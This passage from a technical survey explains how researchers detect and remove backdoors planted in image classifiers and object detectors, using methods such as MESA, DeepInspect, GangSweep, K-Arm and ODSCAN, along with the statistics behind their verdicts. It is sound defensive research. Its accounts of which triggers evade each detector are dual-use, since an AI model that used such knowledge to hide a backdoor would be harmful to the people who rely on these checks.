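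A mismatch between the reconstructed trigger and the planted one matters little for detection but makes repair less effective. Abad and colleagues tried unlearning with alternative triggers generated from the backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 95% for three kinds of backdoor, including BadNets. For a fourth kind, it fell almost to chance on CIFAR-10 but remained high on CIFAR-100.

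Three methods from 2019 and 2020 replace the single pattern with a generator, a neural network that produces many candidate triggers.

### MESA: covering all the triggers that work

Image generators normally learn from examples of what they should produce, but the defender has no example triggers to train on, because even the attacker doesn't know the full set of working triggers. The defender can only paste a candidate trigger onto clean images and measure how often the model outputs the target label. Qiao and colleagues designed the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA) to learn from these tests alone.

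Let F(x) be the attack success rate of a trigger x. For a 3 × 3 colour trigger, x is a list of 27 numbers. MESA picks N evenly spaced thresholds, β<sub>i</sub> = i/N, and for each one considers the set of triggers that beat it:

X<sub>i</sub> = {x : F(x) > β<sub>i</sub>}

Each set lies inside the one for the next lower threshold. A separate generator learns each set and should produce all of its triggers equally often. Stacking the sets gives a staircase that approximates F:

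F(x) ≈ (number of sets that contain x)/N

With ten thresholds, a trigger that works 73% of the time belongs to the seven sets from 0.1 to 0.7, so the staircase has a height of 0.7 for that trigger. With N thresholds, the error is at most 1/N if the generators learn their sets perfectly.

A generator G turns random noise z into a trigger. Its training minimises

max(0, β<sub>i</sub> − F(G(z))) − α·H

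where H is the entropy of the generator's output, a measure of how varied its triggers are, which a second network estimates. The first term drops to zero once a trigger beats the threshold, so making it any stronger brings no benefit. The entropy term then spreads the output across the whole set. If α is too small, the generator keeps producing a few similar triggers, and if it is too large, the generator drifts towards triggers that don't work. The model's confidence in the target label stands in for F during training, because a count of successes changes in jumps and gives the optimiser no direction.

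Qiao and colleagues tested a version that is cruder than the theory. It uses only three thresholds (0.5, 0.8 and 0.9), and the repair uses either one generator or a roughly equal mixture of all three.

The defender supplies the backdoored model, clean images and the approximate size of the trigger. MESA runs once for every label and treats a label as attacked if the generated triggers' success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. For each attacked label, the defender then runs ten rounds of unlearning, adding freshly generated triggers to about 1% of the clean images.

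The main experiment covered black-and-white triggers of 3 × 3 pixels. There are 512 of these, or 51 if rotations, reflections and colour inversions are left out. Qiao and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 model with each of the 51. The generated triggers had an average success rate above 94.3% for the true target label and below 5.8% for every other label. Before repair, the planted triggers worked 92.3% to 99.8% of the time. With the threshold at 0.9, repair reduced this to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Retraining with the attacker's actual trigger, which a defender wouldn't have, reduced it to 2.4%.

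For comparison, they repaired the same models with a single reconstructed trigger, repeating this ten times for each planted trigger. This worked about as well as MESA for the easy triggers. For the hard ones, the results varied greatly between runs, and the worst run left the attack with a success rate above 51%. The comparison is informative because the single-trigger search was also given the trigger's size and differed from MESA mainly in producing one pattern. It isn't quite a test of Neural Cleanse, though, which uses a mask and puts its trigger on 20% of the retraining images.

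MESA's good results depend on a lot of prior knowledge. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls the known trigger size a strong assumption. Qiao and colleagues list the fixed shape and size among their method's limitations, and suggest learning a transparency value for each pixel, which would let the generator find the shape. The defence also had 8,000 clean images, and its search pasted triggers at random positions, exactly as the attack had.

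All the models in these tests were backdoored, so the results are better evidence about MESA's use for repair than for detection. Whether MESA found a trigger in a clean model would depend on the trigger size the defender assumed. Few 3 × 3 patterns can control a clean classifier, but a defender who allowed much larger ones would probably find patterns that work for clean labels too.

*Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022) later used MESA's approximator in a method called BaEraser, and reports that it cut the success of three attacks by 99% on average across four datasets. According to *Machine Unlearning* (2024), BaEraser first recovers the triggers as MESA does, then reverses the training that planted the backdoor, with a penalty that limits the loss of ordinary accuracy.

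### DeepInspect: starting without any clean images

Neural Cleanse, TABOR and MESA all need clean images to paste triggers onto. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) point out in *DeepInspect* that people who share a model often keep the training data private. Their detector needs only the input size, the number of labels and the model's confidence scores for any picture the defender submits.

DeepInspect begins by making substitute data through model inversion, a technique that recovers training-like images from a trained model. For each label t, it adjusts an image x to minimise

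c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

Here f(x; t) is the model's confidence that x belongs to label t, and AuxInfo is an optional term for anything else the defender knows about the images. The model assigns the resulting image to t with high confidence, whether or not it looks like a real photograph. In their timing tests, Chen and colleagues recovered five such images per label.

They then train one conditional generator for all labels. It receives random noise z and a label t, and produces a trigger G(z, t), which is added to the picture. The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network, the discriminator. In an ordinary GAN both networks learn. In DeepInspect the model under inspection serves as the discriminator and stays fixed, while the generator minimises

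L = L<sub>trigger</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>·L<sub>GAN</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>·L<sub>pert</sub>

- L<sub>trigger</sub> is small when the model assigns the altered picture to t.
- L<sub>GAN</sub> is meant to stop the model from telling altered pictures from unaltered ones, and pushes its output for the altered picture towards 1.
- L<sub>pert</sub> = max(0, |G(z, t)| − threshold) penalises a trigger only for the amount by which its L1 norm exceeds a limit that the defender chooses.

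The defender sets the weights so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time. For large images, the generator works in a compressed space, which another network learns from the recovered data.

Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect a black-box method because it uses no information about the model's internals. That label is debatable, since model inversion and the generator's training both rely on gradients, and computing gradients through a network usually requires its weights. A defender with only confidence scores would have to estimate the gradients from many queries, and Guo, Tondi and Barni note that DeepInspect assumes an unlimited number of queries.

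In the last step, DeepInspect looks for a label whose triggers are abnormally small. It takes the median trigger size over all labels, keeps only the labels below it, and computes their median distance from it. It multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label is suspicious if its trigger size is below the median by more than twice this scaled distance.

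Using only the lower half can expose a small trigger that widely scattered large triggers would otherwise hide. Suppose nine labels have trigger sizes 20, 50, 54, 57, 60, 90, 110, 130 and 180. The median is 60, and the smallest trigger lies 40 below it. The distances in the lower half are 40, 10, 6 and 3, with a median of 8, so the smallest trigger scores 40/(1.4826 × 8) ≈ 3.4. With all nine distances, the median is 30 and the score is only 0.9.

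Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five infected models and their clean counterparts, repeating each run ten times. The models were classifiers for MNIST and traffic signs, a 1,000-label ImageNet model, and the Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark face models that Wang and colleagues had used. The infected models scored between 3.15 and 6.91, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. On traffic signs, DeepInspect detected square triggers of every size tested, up to 16 × 16 pixels, whereas Neural Cleanse missed the 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 squares. In another MNIST test, one trigger sent pictures to a label drawn at random from a set of three, five or seven. DeepInspect detected the backdoors with three and five labels, and Neural Cleanse detected none.

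These comparisons favor DeepInspect, because Neural Cleanse was designed for clean data but had to use the same recovered images. When Chen and colleagues gave both methods clean data, the two performed about equally well. So DeepInspect works better with poor substitute images, but its paper doesn't show that it detects more than Neural Cleanse when clean data is available.

An independent comparison in *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was much less favourable to DeepInspect. It tested DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse on a common platform against eight attacks, with ten infected models per attack. DeepInspect's mean anomaly index for the target label lay between 0.01 and 0.76, below the detection threshold of 2 for every attack. Neural Cleanse's mean was above the threshold for six of them. DeepInspect's lack of clean data is a plausible cause of its weaker results, but this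 comparison doesn't isolate it.

The size penalty may also have contributed. For the BadNets models, DeepInspect's triggers had a mean L1 norm of 9.65, close to the planted trigger's 9, while those from Neural Cleanse had shrunk to 4.98. L<sub>pert</sub> does not push the generator to shrink a trigger below the chosen limit. If the limit is too high, the triggers for infected and clean labels can be about the same size.

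Chen and colleagues also used the generator to repair models, pasting its triggers onto 15% of the recovered images for unlearning. Attack success fell from at least 97.4% to between 7.4% and 9.7%, and accuracy dropped by at most 0.7 percentage points. With clean data, they could reduce attack success to about 3%, which suggests that repair is somewhat less effective with recovered images.

Later methods also work with little or no clean data. *FreeEagle* (2023) generates artificial values for an intermediate layer instead of using images, then examines how the last few layers respond. It reports better results than DF-TND, an earlier detector that needs no data, and than some detectors that use data. *DHBE* (2023) removes backdoors without clean images by transferring a model's ordinary behaviour to a new network while suppressing the backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*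 (2025) describes DeBackdoor, which needs a set of clean samples less than 1% the size of the training set and improves candidate triggers by querying the model, without access to its weights.

### GangSweep: testing whether a change works on other pictures

GangSweep goes back to using clean images, but it stops treating small size as the sign of a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues train a separate generator for each label. Its input is a picture x rather than noise, and its output is a change G(x), which they add to that picture. The generator is therefore free to draw something different for every picture. It minimises

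L = ‖G(x)‖<sub>2</sub> + α·L<sub>adv</sub>

where ‖G(x)‖<sub>2</sub> is the L2 norm of the change, and L<sub>adv</sub> measures how far the target label's probability falls short of the highest other probability. L<sub>adv</sub> is zero once the target label wins. The weight α is 2 while the size term is the smaller of the two and ½ while it is the larger.

For an infected label, the generator tends to draw the same thing every time. On an MNIST model with a trigger for the label 8, it produced nearly the same mark for a picture of a 2 and a picture of a 6, and the mark resembled the planted trigger. For the clean label 0, the two changes looked quite different. GangSweep turns this observation into three measurements:

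- **Persistence** is how often a change drawn for one picture also works on other pictures of the same class. If no label reaches 90%, GangSweep declares the model clean.
- **Shift variance** is V = var(φ(x′) − φ(x)), where φ(x) is the list of raw scores that the model gives to the labels and x′ is the altered picture. It is low for a planted trigger, which moves the scores in a consistent way.
- **Shift distance** is D = max φ(x′) − max φ(x), the rise in the highest score. A planted trigger makes the model very sure of the target label, while an ordinary adversarial change does just enough to alter the output.

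GangSweep looks for labels with low variance (V) and high distance (D). It converts each value into an outlier score relative to the other labels, averages the two scores, and flags the label as infected if the average is above 2.

Zhu and colleagues tested on three infected models whether their rule needed all its parts. In a CIFAR-10 model with four triggers, persistence alone flagged four labels, only one of them correctly. Shift distance flagged an extra, wrong label in the ImageNet model. Shift variance flagged no label in two models and the wrong one in the traffic-sign model. The combination flagged only the right label in all three, though three models is little evidence for a rule with several parts.

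Across MNIST, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, the infected models had anomaly indices above 2 and the clean ones below. The ImageNet test is the most interesting, because the infected model scored 4.39 even though its backdoor worked only on pictures from one class and its trigger could appear in different places. GangSweep also handled large and partly transparent triggers on traffic signs better than Neural Cleanse did. The table gives the anomaly indices for triggers made from the Firefox logo.

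| Trigger | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 pixels | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| 12 × 12 pixels | 8.47 | 1.8 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 2.55 | 1.6 |
| Whole picture, transparency 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
| Whole picture, transparency 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 |
| Whole picture, transparency 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 |
| Whole picture, transparency 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 |

GangSweep found the right label every time, but the 16 × 16 logo and the most transparent one only just passed the threshold.

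GangSweep's generator also recovered several triggers at once. When a backdoor required two squares together, GangSweep reconstructed both, while Neural Cleanse reconstructed only one. When either square alone could activate the backdoor, GangSweep recovered both, while Neural Cleanse returned a mask in an unrelated place. After repair, attack success on CIFAR-10 was below 1% with one, two or four triggers, and with a trigger that switched between two corners. When the attacker had randomly flipped pictures together with their triggers, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time after repair with GangSweep, compared with 74.9% after repair with Neural Cleanse.

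Results on the larger models were weaker, with 5.6% on faces and 9.6% on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy on faces rose from 70.8% to 80.6% after repair, but they had retrained that model on the entire validation set. The gain may therefore come from testing on the same pictures used for retraining.

### Which assumptions remain

The table compares the three methods against the five assumptions behind Neural Cleanse.

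| Assumption | MESA | DeepInspect | GangSweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trigger is small | Keeps it, and needs to know the size | Keeps it | Largely drops it |
| 2. The trigger is fixed | Drops it for position only | Keeps it | Loosens it |
| 3. The trigger works on all classes | Keeps it | Keeps it | Loosens it |
| 4. The trigger lives in pixels | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 5. Few labels are infected | Drops it | Loosens it | Keeps it |

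MESA can drop the fifth assumption because it compares each label with a fixed success rate rather than with the other labels. However, Qiao and colleagues didn't test it on models with several infected labels. The only evidence that DeepInspect loosens the same assumption is its MNIST test, where it still worked with half the labels infected but failed with seven of the ten infected.

Guo, Tondi and Barni say that all methods of this kind assume a trigger that works on every class. GangSweep is a partial exception because it measures persistence within one class at a time. It detected the ImageNet backdoor, but this was in a single model with ten classes.

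All three detectors search only for changes to pixels. GangSweep comes closest to finding other kinds of trigger, because its generator takes the picture as input and could in principle imitate a warp or a colour filter, which affects each picture differently. But a change computed for one picture would often fail on the next, and the persistence test would discard it. For the same reason, GangSweep misses backdoors that use a separate trigger for every picture.

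## Reducing the cost of checking every label

Most of the methods described so far run a separate search for each label, so a model with more labels takes longer to check. Source-specific backdoors require many more searches, because the defender has to search every ordered pair of source and target labels. A model with N labels has N(N − 1) such pairs, so the defender needs 90 searches instead of 10 for handwritten digits, 1,806 instead of 43 for traffic signs, and 999,000 instead of 1,000 for a full ImageNet model.

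*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse needed more than 55 hours to check one ImageNet model label by label. At that speed, checking every ordered pair of labels would take over six years. Neural Cleanse could not finish checking even the 506 pairs in a 23-label model within 15 hours.

To speed up their scan of YouTube Face, Wang and colleagues ran about ten steps of the search for every label, then finished the search only for the labels with the smallest triggers so far. This shortcut can miss the backdoor because trigger sizes after a few steps may not predict the final sizes. Shen and colleagues show an infected model with 14 labels where the time limit allowed a full search for only five. After ten steps, the target label's trigger was still larger than most of the others, so the shortcut dropped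 that label.

### One search for all labels

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, avoid the loop over labels altogether. A planted trigger sends every picture to the same label, so it also makes the model's outputs for all pictures nearly identical. A defender can search for a pattern with this second property without naming a label. Their Scalable Trojan Scanner minimises

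Σ<sub>j≠k</sub> ‖f(x′<sub>j</sub>) − f(x′<sub>k</sub>)‖<sub>2</sub> + λ·|m|

where f(x′<sub>j</sub>) is the model's full list of label probabilities for picture j with the trigger applied. No target label appears in the formula, so one search is enough whether the model has 10 labels or 1,000. The correct labels don't appear either, so the defender can use unlabelled pictures.

The scanner's verdict depends on the entropy of the labels the model assigns, not on the trigger's size. The scanner applies the trigger it has found to all the pictures, records the share p<sub>i</sub> that the model assigns to each label, and computes the entropy, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>. The entropy is 0 if every picture gets the same label, and about 5.4 if the model spreads them evenly over 43 labels. With 43 labels, a trigger that works at least 99% of the time can't produce an entropy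 above 0.135, which the scanner uses as its threshold.

Harikumar and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 infected small networks for traffic signs, and another 50 of each for CIFAR-10. The scanner gave the clean traffic-sign models scores between 4.85 and 5.04 and the infected ones at most 0.011, and it also separated the CIFAR-10 models perfectly. Neural Cleanse flagged every infected model too, but its F1 score (which combines missed backdoors and false alarms) was only 0.68 on traffic signs, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 47 of the 50 clean models. In Neural Cleanse's original tests, every clean model stayed below the threshold, so the way Harikumar and colleagues trained the models or ran Neural Cleanse may explain part of the difference in false alarms.

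The scanner took about two hours for ten traffic-sign models, while Neural Cleanse took more than nine. The scanner replaces 43 searches with one, but the saving is limited because that search takes almost ten times as long as a search for one label. The advantage should grow with the number of labels, but neither dataset had more than 43.

All the triggers in these tests were square patches of randomly coloured pixels, from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8, and the search allowed only patches up to a size chosen in advance. Harikumar and colleagues leave triggers made of separate parts and models with several target labels to future work. Source-specific backdoors are harder for this approach because a clean model already gives nearly the same output for pictures that all come from one class, so the search would succeed with no trigger.

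### Choosing which label to search next

Shen and colleagues keep the separate searches but divide the time between them more carefully. Their detector, K-Arm, treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces K slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but playing them all equally wastes money.

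In K-Arm, each arm is either a label or an ordered pair of labels, so a model with N labels has N + N(N − 1) = N² arms. To play an arm is to continue its search, which uses the same formula as Neural Cleanse, until it finds a smaller trigger that still works on 99% of the images. The attempt fails if ten passes over the images produce no such trigger. The full procedure is as follows:

1. K-Arm discards unlikely arms by looking at the model's scores for clean images. During poisoned training, the model sees ordinary features of many classes together with the target label, so that label tends to score unusually high even without a trigger. K-Arm keeps a label only if it ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the images. For a pair, the target label has to rank that high for at least 90% of the images from the source class.
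2. It plays every remaining arm twice as a warm-up and records the trigger sizes.
3. It scores each arm by adding two numbers: how fast the trigger has shrunk per unit of search time, and 100,000 divided by its current size. A trigger of size 2,000 gets 50 points for size, and one of size 200 gets 500. Early in the search most triggers are large, so progress matters more. Later the shrinking slows down and size takes over.
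4. It picks the next arm to play. With a probability of 70% this is the arm with the highest score, and otherwise it is any arm at random. The scores are updated and the choice repeats.
5. It stops when it has a small enough trigger or runs out of time. The model counts as infected if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, which Shen and colleagues set at 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet.

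The random choices protect against misleading early scores. In one infected model, the target label's trigger remained larger than many others and stood out only in the fifth round of the search. In a sample of 400 infected models, the target label had the smallest trigger in 60–70% after the warm-up and in about 90% by the end. Shen and colleagues left the remaining 10% to future work.

When K-Arm searches pairs of labels, it also checks that it isn't mistaking a natural trigger for a backdoor. If two traffic signs look alike, a small pattern can make the model mistake the first for the second, and another small pattern can usually do the reverse. A planted backdoor tends to work in only one direction, so K-Arm searches in both directions and favours pairs for which one direction is much easier than the other.

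The table shows what each part contributed on TrojAI competition models, averaged over rounds 2 to 4. It excludes backdoors activated by colour filters.

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | about 32,000 |
| Neural Cleanse with its shortcut | 55% | 3,467 |
| K-Arm without steps 1 and the two-way check | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm with step 1 | 78% | 138 |
| K-Arm with step 1 and the two-way check | 89% | 278 |

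The bandit scheme takes about half as long as the Neural Cleanse shortcut and is much more accurate. But discarding unlikely arms at the start speeds up the scan far more than the scheduling does. The same is true on ImageNet, where Neural Cleanse took 221,000 seconds per model, scheduling alone took 19,000, and adding the first step cut this to 224. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm saves 62–99% of the scanning time overall, compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a detector that looks for suspicious neurons.

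Shen and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse is less accurate because it searches every label to the end, and a thorough search on clean labels finds many small natural triggers, which cause false alarms. The first step also has a weakness, because it depends on a side effect of poisoning. When Shen and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knew about this step, detection became much less reliable, although the backdoored models also lost accuracy on ordinary inputs.

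### Heatmaps instead of triggers

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) needs less computation because it doesn't reconstruct a trigger. For each label, it computes a heatmap that shows which pixels of a clean image would most increase the label's score. This takes one backward pass through the network for each image and label, rather than hundreds of optimisation steps. The heatmaps for an infected label tend to highlight one small, compact area and to look the same for every image. NeuronInspect measures these properties, combines them into one number per label, and applies an outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse.

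NeuronInspect took 3.8 seconds on a handwritten-digit model, compared with 44 for Neural Cleanse, and 54 seconds on a traffic-sign model, compared with 557. It still checks every label, so its running time grows with the number of labels. NeuronInspect also identified the right label in all 20 infected traffic-sign models, with triggers of up to 14 × 14 pixels. Neural Cleanse identified it in 13, a much better result than Guo and colleagues had reported for triggers of the same sizes.

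The tests included only one clean model per dataset, so they give almost no information about false alarms. Huang and colleagues also used different weights for the two datasets when combining the measurements. A heatmap doesn't give the defender a trigger to use for unlearning.

### Object detection

Checking every possibility is impractical for an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in a photograph and labels it. A backdoor in such a model can change an object's label, make the object disappear, make a nonexistent one appear, or move a box. A search therefore has to cover the trigger's position and the box it affects, as well as the target label. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts N × B × B combinations, where B is the number of possible boxes. A picture of only 300 × 300 pixels has about two billion possible boxes.

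One TrojAI round on object detection allowed 10 minutes per model. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit.

ODSCAN first looks for likely pairs of source and target labels. It places random patches on or near objects of each class, records how much the model's scores lean towards every other class, and keeps the five pairs with the highest scores. Cheng and colleagues reason that a backdoor brings its source and target classes close together, so even a meaningless patch moves the scores slightly towards the target. The method also counts the background as a class, so an object that disappears has changed from its own class to background, and a box that moves is one object disappearing and another appearing. One kind of search can therefore cover all four effects.

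Next, ODSCAN restricts the places it considers. It puts the trigger only on or around the chosen object, assuming that a distant trigger rarely has a reliable effect. For the affected box, it uses the candidates that the model produces. SSD, a common type of object detector, generates 8,732 candidate boxes for each picture and discards all but a handful. The full set covers the picture well enough that one candidate is usually close to any box the attacker might want.

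ODSCAN doesn't have to try the candidates one by one either. For the first 20 passes, it optimises the trigger to push all the relevant boxes towards the target label. Most boxes hardly change, but confidence in the target label rises slightly for a few. For the next 10 passes, it weights each box by that confidence, so the search concentrates on the boxes that have started to change. In the example Cheng and colleagues plot, the error falls slowly in the first phase and then drops sharply.

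The search also keeps the trigger inside a small square, usually 5–10% of the picture's width, and trims it to a polygon. A model counts as infected if the resulting patch works on at least 60% of the images and gives the target label a confidence of at least 0.8. The confidence threshold is included because adversarial patches can work on more than half of the images even in a clean model.

Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on 304 clean and 290 infected models from two TrojAI rounds. Its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification. In a more detailed comparison, ODSCAN caught 95% of the infected models and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones, while Neural Cleanse caught 35% and wrongly flagged 20%. A scan in the later round took about seven minutes. The adapted scanners were not designed for object detection, so the gap reflects the difficulty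 of that task more than the quality of those methods on ordinary classifiers. But ODSCAN also beat the best rival entry in the later round's competition, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.76.

### What a faster search leaves open

K-Arm's speed made it practical to look for source-specific backdoors in large models. In a test on 13 ImageNet models, six of which had source-specific backdoors, K-Arm classified every model correctly, taking a little over an hour per model.

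K-Arm's search is faster, but it still looks for a small patch, and Shen and colleagues explicitly exclude large triggers and colour filters. They also tested eight infected models whose triggers change from image to image, and K-Arm detected them all. It used only the scores for clean images from its first step, because the search can't rely on finding an unusually small trigger for such a backdoor.

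ODSCAN's assumptions hurt its performance more. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested it on backdoors in which one trigger affects every object in the scene. They used three attacks, two datasets and two types of detector, with 18 infected and 18 clean models for each combination. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50% in all 12 settings. On a further set of attacks and detectors, its mean AUC was 0.58.

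Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute ODSCAN's failure to two assumptions: that the backdoor turns one particular class into another, and that the trigger is a patch of a single colour. The first does not fully explain the failure, because one of the three attacks relabels every object in the picture, and Cheng and colleagues had used ODSCAN to detect this attack with 95–100% accuracy on 60 models of their own. The two teams used different datasets and triggers, so ODSCAN's success probably depends heavily on such details. The second explanation is debatable, because ODSCAN's published formula lets the colour vary from pixel to pixel. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also raised the number of optimisation steps from 30 to 100, but ODSCAN still found no meaningful trigger.

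## Deciding whether a small trigger means a backdoor

However fast the search, the defender still has to decide when the smallest candidate trigger is small enough to count as a backdoor. Neural Cleanse makes this decision with the anomaly index:

anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between each trigger's size and the median size. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation, as in DeepInspect. The detector raises an alarm when the index is above 2.

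### Three examples

The table applies the formula to three invented models with ten labels each.

| Trigger sizes | Median | MAD | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 63 | 57.5 | 3 | 10.2 |
| 40, 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 63 | 57.5 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61 | 35.5 | 23.5 | 0.70 |

The first model has one infected label, with a trigger of size 12. That is 45.5 below the median size, while the other nine triggers differ from the median by 0.5 to 5.5. The median of the ten distances is 3, so the index is 45.5/(1.4826 × 3) ≈ 10.2, which clearly flags the label. The index uses medians because one tiny trigger hardly changes them. With the mean and standard deviation, the same trigger would score only about 2.8, because it would increase the standard deviation used to judge it.

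The second model is clean, but one of its classes is somewhat easier to reach than the others. The trigger for that class has size 40, which stands out only because the other nine sizes are so close together, so the index of 3.9 is a false alarm. If those nine sizes were spread twice as widely around the same median, the index would be 1.97 and the model would pass.

In the third model, five of the ten labels are infected. The median size now falls in the gap between the infected and clean labels, so every label is far from it and a distance of 24.5 is not unusual. The index is only 0.70, and the detector misses all five backdoors. With just one fewer infected label (a clean 56 in place of the 14), the index would be 7.7. Clean sizes vary more in real models, which probably helps explain why detection on traffic signs failed well before half the labels were infected.

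The index threshold of 2 is a rule of thumb. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor, but that probability also depends on how common backdoors are, and the test picks out the smallest of many triggers. If trigger sizes for clean labels followed a normal distribution, any one label would fall more than two standard deviations below the median about 2% of the time. The smallest of ten labels would do so about 21% of the time, and the smallest of 43 about 63%. Real sizes evidently don't follow that distribution, because the clean models in the original Neural Cleanse experiments all stayed below 2, even with more than a thousand labels.

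### Models with two labels

Many useful classifiers have only two labels, for instance "healthy" and "diseased". *Towards A Critical Evaluation*, which also reports failures on very deep networks, proves that the index can never flag such a model. Let the two trigger sizes be t<sub>1</sub> < t<sub>2</sub>. Their median is the midpoint, (t<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>2</sub>)/2. Both sizes lie (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)/2 away from it, so this is also the MAD, and

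anomaly index = [(t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)/2] / [1.4826 × (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67.

The two trigger sizes cancel out of the formula, so the index is 0.67 whether the triggers are one and ten thousand pixels or 50 and 51 pixels. If the sizes are equal, the formula becomes 0/0 and the index is undefined.

The index is hardly more reliable with three labels. Trigger sizes of 30, 57 and 58 give a MAD of 1 and an index of 18. If the 58 were 90, the MAD would be 27 and the index would fall back to 0.67. The verdict on the smallest trigger therefore depends almost entirely on whether the other two happen to be similar in size.

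### Hypothesis tests

A research group at Pennsylvania State University replaced the index with a statistical test that allows for the number of comparisons. The version in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) looks for faint changes added to the picture, rather than patches that replace part of it. For each ordered pair of source and target labels, it gradually builds up a change until a set share of the source images, for example 80%, moves to the target label. A model with K labels yields K(K − 1) sizes. The test works with their reciprocals, so a suspiciously small change becomes a suspiciously large number:

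1. Set aside the K − 1 largest reciprocals. A backdoor with one target label can affect at most that many pairs.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers with a long right tail, to the remaining (K − 1)² values. The fit allows for the fact that these are only the smaller ones.
3. Compute p = 1 − G(r<sub>max</sub>)<sup>K(K−1)</sup>, where r<sub>max</sub> is the largest reciprocal and G(r) is the probability that a clean pair's reciprocal is at most r.
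4. Flag the model if p is below 0.05.

The exponent accounts for the number of pairs, which the anomaly index does not. Suppose a single clean pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reciprocal at least as large as r<sub>max</sub>. Ten labels give 90 pairs, so p = 1 − 0.999<sup>90</sup> ≈ 0.086, which is too high to raise an alarm. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, p drops to about 0.009 and the test flags the model. In principle, the defender can also choose the false-alarm rate, since a threshold of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean models. That holds only if the gamma curve fits the clean pairs and the pairs are independent, and pairs with the same target label are unlikely to be fully independent.

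The method also corrects for classes that the model already confuses. If the model mistakes many unmodified trucks for cars, a small change is enough to move most of the rest, and the pair looks infected. The method uses how the error rate rose as the change grew to estimate how large the change would have needed to be without the existing confusion.

A variant in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) tests each label in turn. It leaves out the K − 1 pairs that lead to the label, fits the curve to the rest, and computes a p-value. It then computes the probability that the smallest of K p-values would be this low by chance, which is 1 − (1 − p<sub>min</sub>)<sup>K</sup>. With ten labels and a smallest p-value of 0.004, this probability is 0.039.

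These tests still need clean pairs for comparison, and a two-label model has only two pairs. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) therefore avoids comparing labels. Its method finds a minimal change that alters the label of one clean image, then applies that change to the other images of the same class. In a clean model, this change tends to work only on the original image, but in an infected model the search is likely to find something close to the trigger, which works on the others too. The expected transferability (ET) is the average share of the other images whose labels switch.

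Xiang and colleagues flag a label if ET is above ½, whatever the dataset. The number comes from a short calculation. Pick two images of a class at random. Let P<sub>both</sub> be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and P<sub>none</sub> the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the transfer is one-way, and by symmetry half of those go in each direction. So

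ET = P<sub>both</sub> + ½(1 − P<sub>both</sub> − P<sub>none</sub>) = ½ + ½(P<sub>both</sub> − P<sub>none</sub>).

ET exceeds ½ exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. The algebra doesn't guarantee that ET is at most ½ for clean models. For that, Xiang and colleagues rely on earlier work on adversarial examples and on their own check of six clean classifiers, where a single change that caused two images to be misclassified was usually larger than the change either image needed alone.

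The method repeats the search from random starting points, adding every image that switches, until the set of switched images stops growing. It needs about 20 clean images per class. Xiang and colleagues tested it on two-label models built from six image datasets. In most groups of infected models, both labels were targets, so there was no clean label. Combined with the mask-and-pattern search from Neural Cleanse, the method found every target label in 103 of 105 models with patch triggers but wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean models. With a search for faint added changes, it fully identified 136 of 145 infected models and raised no false alarms.

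They also showed why a fixed limit on trigger size can't replace the ET threshold. Within one dataset, mask size separated infected from clean labels fairly well, but the right cut-off differed between datasets, partly because larger images need larger masks. The same ET threshold worked across datasets. It also worked on nine models with 10 or 100 labels and one to three backdoors each. The highest ET in each of these models was between 0.65 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.27 in the three clean models.

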